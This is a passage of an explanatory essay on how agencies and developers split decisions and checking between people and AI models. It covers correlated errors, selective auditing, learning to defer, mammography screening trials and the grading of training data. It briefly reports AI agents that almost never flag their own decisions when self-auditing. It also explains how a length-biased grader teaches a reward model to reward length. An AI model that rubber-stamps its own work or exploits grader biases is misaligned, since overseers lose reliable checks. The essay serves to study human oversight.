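In baseball, either side can challenge a call, so both kinds of mistake can be exposed. But Almog and colleagues cite 2026 work by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, which found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven.

Hawk-Eye is also nearly perfect at its task, and officials had little reason to dispute its rulings. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing machine is just as accurate. Caseworkers who often see a model flag correct rulings as errors could reasonably blame the model when it overrules them, and might change their behaviour less.

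A line call in tennis also depends only on where the ball landed, so an official who disagrees with an accurate camera is wrong. But when a caseworker who has met the claimant disagrees with a model given only the file, she may be biased, or she may have noticed one of Meehl's "broken legs", a decisive fact missing from the file.

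## Choosing who decides and who checks

An agency looking for someone to check its caseworkers may find that the most accurate candidate tends to make the same mistakes they do, while a less accurate one makes different mistakes. The false-agreement formula helps the agency choose between the two candidates. It multiplies the caseworkers' error rate by the candidate's and adds a term for the correlation between their errors.

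### An accurate checker or an independent one

Suppose caseworkers wrongly decide 10 percent of approve-or-refuse claims. Checker A, a model trained on their past decisions, errs on only 5 percent of claims, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with theirs. Checker B, a fixed rule that uses tax and employment records, errs on 12 percent, with no correlation. The shares of all claims on which the caseworker and the checker both err are

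A: 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.6 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.044

B: 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012

| Per 1,000 claims | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so they agree | 44 | 12 |
| Only the caseworker wrong | 56 | 88 |
| Only the checker wrong | 6 | 108 |
| Disagreements to settle | 62 | 196 |

The caseworkers alone would make 100 errors. Checker B flags more of these errors, but more than half of its objections are wrong, so its value depends on who settles the disagreements.

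| How the agency settles disagreements | Errors left with A | Errors left with B |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who is always right | 44 | 12 |
| A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of them | 50 | 32 |
| A coin toss | 75 | 110 |
| The checker's view prevails | 50 | 120 |

B is the better choice if the reviewer is wrong on fewer than about 24 percent of the disputed claims. But the reviewer must settle about 134 more disagreements to prevent at most 32 more errors. Without a competent reviewer, the agency would be worse off with B than with no checker.

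If a third person settles every disagreement, it doesn't matter which of the two judges the agency calls the decider. The choice matters when the checker sees the decider's verdict and may defer to it, or when nobody else can settle disputes.

A small gain in independence can reduce shared errors less than a gain in accuracy. Lowering A's correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 would reduce the shared errors from 4.4 to 3.8 percent of claims. Halving A's error rate would reduce them to 2.5 percent or less, because two judges cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. When Gorbett and colleagues paired probes from different model families, the correlation fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted hardly changed. In their data, the second probe exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's mistakes. B's advantage comes from a much larger difference in correlation.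 An agency will probably get a difference that large by using different information rather than a different vendor.

### Finding out what kind of error it is

Before assigning roles, the agency should have each judge score some files twice. If a model's errors change between runs, people can spot-check the average of several runs. If the errors recur, the checker should be one that tends to make different errors.

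That checker should not be the same model. In a simulation of AI agents that allocate scarce resources, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) found that agents auditing their own decisions flagged well under 1 percent of them. A separate auditor flagged between 7 and 62 percent, depending on the policy it was checking. An auditor that almost never objects provides little check, although these rates do not measure how many flags were correct.

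A caseworker's consistent lean also survives a second reading, and a colleague with the same training may share it. If the agency has an anchor, it may not need a checker at all. The caseworker in the opening example scores claims 6 points too high, with a noise of 4. Subtracting 6 points from her scores lowers her mean squared error from 52 to 16. The agency could also correct the model's 1-point bias and combine the two. If their errors are independent, a score that gives her 80 percent of the weight and the model 20 percent has a mean squared error of 12.8. (She would have to go on scoring as before, which she might not do once she learned about the subtraction.)

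A single correction will not work if she is too generous on some kinds of claim and too harsh on others. The agency then needs a separate estimate for each kind, or a check by a rule or a judge with different information.

Without an anchor, the agency can still reduce noise, but it can't tell which judge is biased. Sometimes the missing anchor is a definition, as with "basic life needs" in the Polish study, and someone with the authority to interpret the regulation has to supply it.

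### What an error costs

If only the total matters, the agency can let errors through and correct the total afterwards. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the agency can estimate the average error to within about 1 point by investigating 400 random claims, which is enough to adjust a budget. But adjusting the budget doesn't help a person whom the agency wrongly refused. When errors harm individuals, the agency has to check decisions before they take effect, and reducing noise matters as much as reducing bias.

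When one kind of error is irreversible, the rule should guard against it. If wrongly stopping someone's benefits could make them lose their home, the agency might stop payments only when both judges agree. This rule also removes the need for a reviewer, because payments continue whenever the judges disagree, and the agency can still stop them later.

| | Caseworker alone | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
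| Qualified people refused | 10% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Unqualified people approved | 10% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

B protects qualified people better but approves twice as many unqualified ones. An agency that cares mainly about overpayment would instead require both judges to approve.

A bias that shifts every score equally matters if an organisation selects candidates using a fixed pass mark, but not if it takes a set number of the highest scorers. Arbuzov simulated 100 candidates for 10 places while the average quality of the pool drifted. Taking the ten highest scorers captured 96 percent of the quality that a perfect judge would have found. With a pass mark set in advance, the figure fell from 85 to 64 percent as the pool changed, mostly because places went unfilled. Under either method, a new judge should rescore the winners, since chance probably raised their first scores.

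If the scores will train a model, shared errors matter more than random ones, because the model can learn them and repeat them for everyone.

### Where to spend human attention

People cannot stay alert through thousands of rulings that are nearly all correct. An agency will usually get more from them if they write the criteria, settle disagreements and investigate random samples than if they approve every ruling.

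Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine targeted and random review. People review every case on which the model's confidence is below a threshold, and a random share γ of the rest. The organisation chooses α, the share of the model's errors that may escape review, and moves the threshold whenever a reviewer finds an error:

- If the case was below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα, where η sets the size of the steps.
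- If the reviewer found it in a spot check, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each error that reviewers find below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η, and each error found in a spot check above the threshold raises it by 17η. The rise is larger because one error found in a 5 percent spot check suggests about 20 errors above the threshold, of which 19 escaped. The threshold returns to its old level once reviewers have found 170 errors below it. By then the model has made about 190 errors and 19 have escaped, which is the 10 percent the organisation allowed.

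This works even when the model is confidently wrong, because the spot checks catch some confident errors and the threshold then rises. Poor confidence scores only make people review more cases. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With η = 0.01, the escape rate could differ from its target by up to 12 percentage points after 1,000 errors and up to 1.2 points after 10,000. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that reviewers correct every error they see, but the experiments on people checking machines give little reason to expect this.

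Targeted review can be far more efficient than random review. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest estimated bias found 55 percent of the candidates harmed by that bias, compared with 6 percent for a random sample of the same size. This method can find only the kind of bias being estimated, so the agency still needs some random checks.

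Some uncertain cases are not worth reviewing either, because the review could not change the decision. Suppose an agency approves everyone with at least a 30 percent chance of qualifying. If a model estimates a claimant's chance at 50 percent, and a reviewer's opinion could move that estimate by at most 10 points, the agency will approve the claim either way. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a method that ranks cases by how much a review is likely to improve the decision. The method did better than simpler rankings in some settings but had no consistent advantage in others.

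An agency can begin with people deciding everything and automate only what the evidence supports. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had experts evaluate selected AI answers to financial questions and used the results to set the strictness of an automatic check that decided which answers could go out unreviewed. As the evaluations accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5 to about 24 percent, and people handled the rest. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

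### Learning to defer

Passing a model's least confident cases to a person helps only if the person does better on them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. An ordinary system would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide.

Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, in which developers train a system to hand over the cases that a person judges better. In training, the system incurs a penalty for the final error, whether the model or the person made it. The ideal rule is to hand over a case x when

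P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

If the model's confidence on a chronic pain claim is 70 percent but caseworkers are right on only 60 percent of such claims, the model should decide. If its confidence on another claim is 90 percent but caseworkers are right on 95 percent of claims like it, the caseworker should decide. When a person is equally accurate on every case, the model should decide whenever its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold equal to that person's accuracy.

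Madras and colleagues tested the idea on partly synthetic data with three simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent on some groups. The deferring systems were more accurate, fairer or both. Mozannar and Sontag later developed a training method that in theory leads to the ideal rule (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020). Both approaches need past cases that include the person's decision and the right answer, so an agency without an anchor can't use them reliably.

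A person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83 percent of healthy mammograms early in the morning and 72 percent late in the morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that considers whether the expert's recent decisions were right. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer, but only with simulated experts. In real use, it would learn about the expert only from cases that it had handed to the expert and that somebody had verified.

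Deferral can make people less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral systems tend to hand over rare kinds of case, so reviewers may see an unusual mix. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. When 90 percent of the images were smooth, participants classified 62 percent of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72 percent when the mix was even. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect variety and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so trained reviewers might do better. Telling reviewers what mix to expect would be an easy precaution.

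Each handover also lengthens the queue for everyone else. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the penalty for deferring vary with the experts' workload. When reviewers can't keep up, the order in which they review cases matters. In the simulation of separate auditors, reviewing the riskiest cases first raised coverage from 66 to 92 percent with the same number of reviews.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether people who are given a case to decide should see the AI's estimate. Their participants judged whether statements were true. The best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on those uncertain cases made almost no difference. On confident cases, people who saw the AI's estimate did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted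 their own information too much.

Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar had similarly concluded from a medical experiment that, unless people's mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, cases should go to a person or to the AI, but rarely to a person with AI assistance.

Deferring to people becomes less valuable as models improve. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

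### Breast screening in Sweden

In most organised breast screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists read every scan. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a consensus or arbitration process usually follows when they disagree or both suspect cancer. Having two readers catches errors that one would miss, but it means radiologists spend a lot of time on healthy women's scans.

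The Swedish trial in which AI support raised detection and cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent assigned the roles differently, using an AI risk score to set how many radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

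| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12 percent lower with AI support. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the rate was not much worse with AI, and it did.

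Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the scans.

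This division of roles suits reading scans for cancer. Later diagnoses provide a partial check on whether the scans were read correctly. Missing a cancer can cause irreversible harm, so a second reader checks the scans more likely to show cancer, and the AI never clears a scan by itself.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial in which the AI strategy treated low-risk scans as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers applied this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64 percent and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading. But it recalled about 15 percent more women for further tests, so it did not meet the trial's requirement that recalls be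 no worse.

Other researchers have added the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and any scan with a high AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement keeps the three judgments separate but saves no reading time.

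### Reasons for human authority besides accuracy

Suppose a model decided benefit claims more accurately than any official. There would still be arguments for having officials decide.

One objection to letting a model decide claims concerns dignity. Losing an income can change someone's life, and claimants may feel that only a person who understands this should make the decision. But an official with a pile of files may give each claim little thought, and it is also degrading to tell the truth and be wrongly refused. If officials err on one more claim in a hundred than the model would, an agency with 10,000 claims wrongly decides 100 more of them. The people affected might have preferred the model. An agency could tell claimants both error rates and let them choose.

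Accountability is another reason to have a person decide. A court can question an official about her reasons and hold her responsible, which it cannot do with a program. One reply is that the court can question the managers who chose the program and set its rules. Putting an official's name on each decision may hide the managers' responsibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against adding a person to deflect accountability. It describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review.

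A right to be heard is valuable only if the listener can change the result. The EDPS reports that Polish job centres let advisers override a program that sorted jobseekers into categories, but that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A hearing need not come before every decision, because most people whom a model approves have nothing to contest. But the people who most need a hearing may be the least able to appeal. This is a reason to offer hearings automatically before a refusal takes effect.

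Values also change, and a model trained on decisions from 2020 will tend to apply the standards of 2020. Officials who meet claimants may notice that a rule has stopped making sense, but officials who never handle a case are unlikely to. Defenders of automation can answer that updating one model is quicker than retraining thousands of officials, but that helps only after somebody has noticed the problem and people have agreed on a new standard.

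These arguments conflict with accuracy only if each person is owed a human decision, because the agency must then accept more errors wherever the model is more accurate. If it is enough for people to control the criteria, hear objections and be able to reverse any ruling, a model can make many of the first decisions. We cannot use accuracy figures to decide which of these views is right.

### Benefit claims and training data

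The same questions lead to different arrangements for benefit claims and for the grading of answers that developers use to train AI models.

| | Benefit claims | Grading training data |
|---|---|---|
| Do errors change on a second attempt? | Rerun and average if they do | Matters less, since more examples also dilute random errors |
| Is there an anchor? | Investigations of sampled claims | Exact checks for much maths and code; expert judgment elsewhere |
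| Where does the harm fall? | On each claimant | On later users, through what the model learns |
| Can one error be irreversible? | Yes | Rarely, for a single grade |
| Will someone select or train on the output? | Only if it trains a later model | Yes |
| Can a checker stay alert? | Not over thousands of routine claims | Not over millions of grades |

For benefit claims, the agency should first write down what its criteria mean. It could then have the model score each file several times and use the average. Suppose the model would approve 6,000 of 10,000 claims and refuse 4,000. Caseworkers decide those 4,000 without seeing the model's verdict, and the agency refuses a claim at once only if the caseworker and the model would both refuse it. If they disagree on 500 claims, a senior official decides those after hearing the claimants. People then handle 4,500 decisions instead of 10,000, and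 concentrate on wrongful refusals, the mistakes that do the most lasting damage.

The agency would also investigate random samples of the approvals, in case the model is too generous, and of the refusals on which both judges agreed, in case they share an error. Some files should go straight to a person. The EDPS mentions those with conflicting income records or undocumented hardship. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) similarly leaves fraud checks with analysts until recent random audits support automating them.

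A grader who makes more mistakes can be the better choice for producing training data. Suppose two graders each pick the better of two answers, and the longer answer is better half the time. Grader X reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random. Grader Y errs only 5 percent of the time, but always in favour of the longer answer. Y is clearly preferable for a single verdict. Over many verdicts, however, X picks the longer answer 50 percent of the time and Y picks it 55 percent of the time, so a reward model trained on Y's verdicts can learn to reward length by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Under the assumptions of the earlier example about raters under strain, training would turn an even chance of a long or a short answer into 88 to 12. X's errors would only weaken the signal, and the developer could offset that with more data.

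A developer should therefore not spend most of its human effort regrading individual answers. People can write the grading criteria, test the graders for biases towards things like longer answers or a particular language, and build a set of answers with carefully established grades. They should also examine the highest-scoring answers, since training reinforces whatever the graders overrate.

Carefully choosing which answers people grade may help less than theory suggests. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that assigns human labels to the tasks where they best correct an AI's predictions. The method matched the accuracy of spreading labels evenly while using up to 22.7 percent fewer labels in synthetic tests, but only 4.5 percent fewer on a real survey.

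A single bad grade seldom matters when training a model, but the model may later do work where one failure is disastrous. The developer then has to test the model itself on that work, because graders with a low average error rate could still all have missed the same dangerous behaviour.
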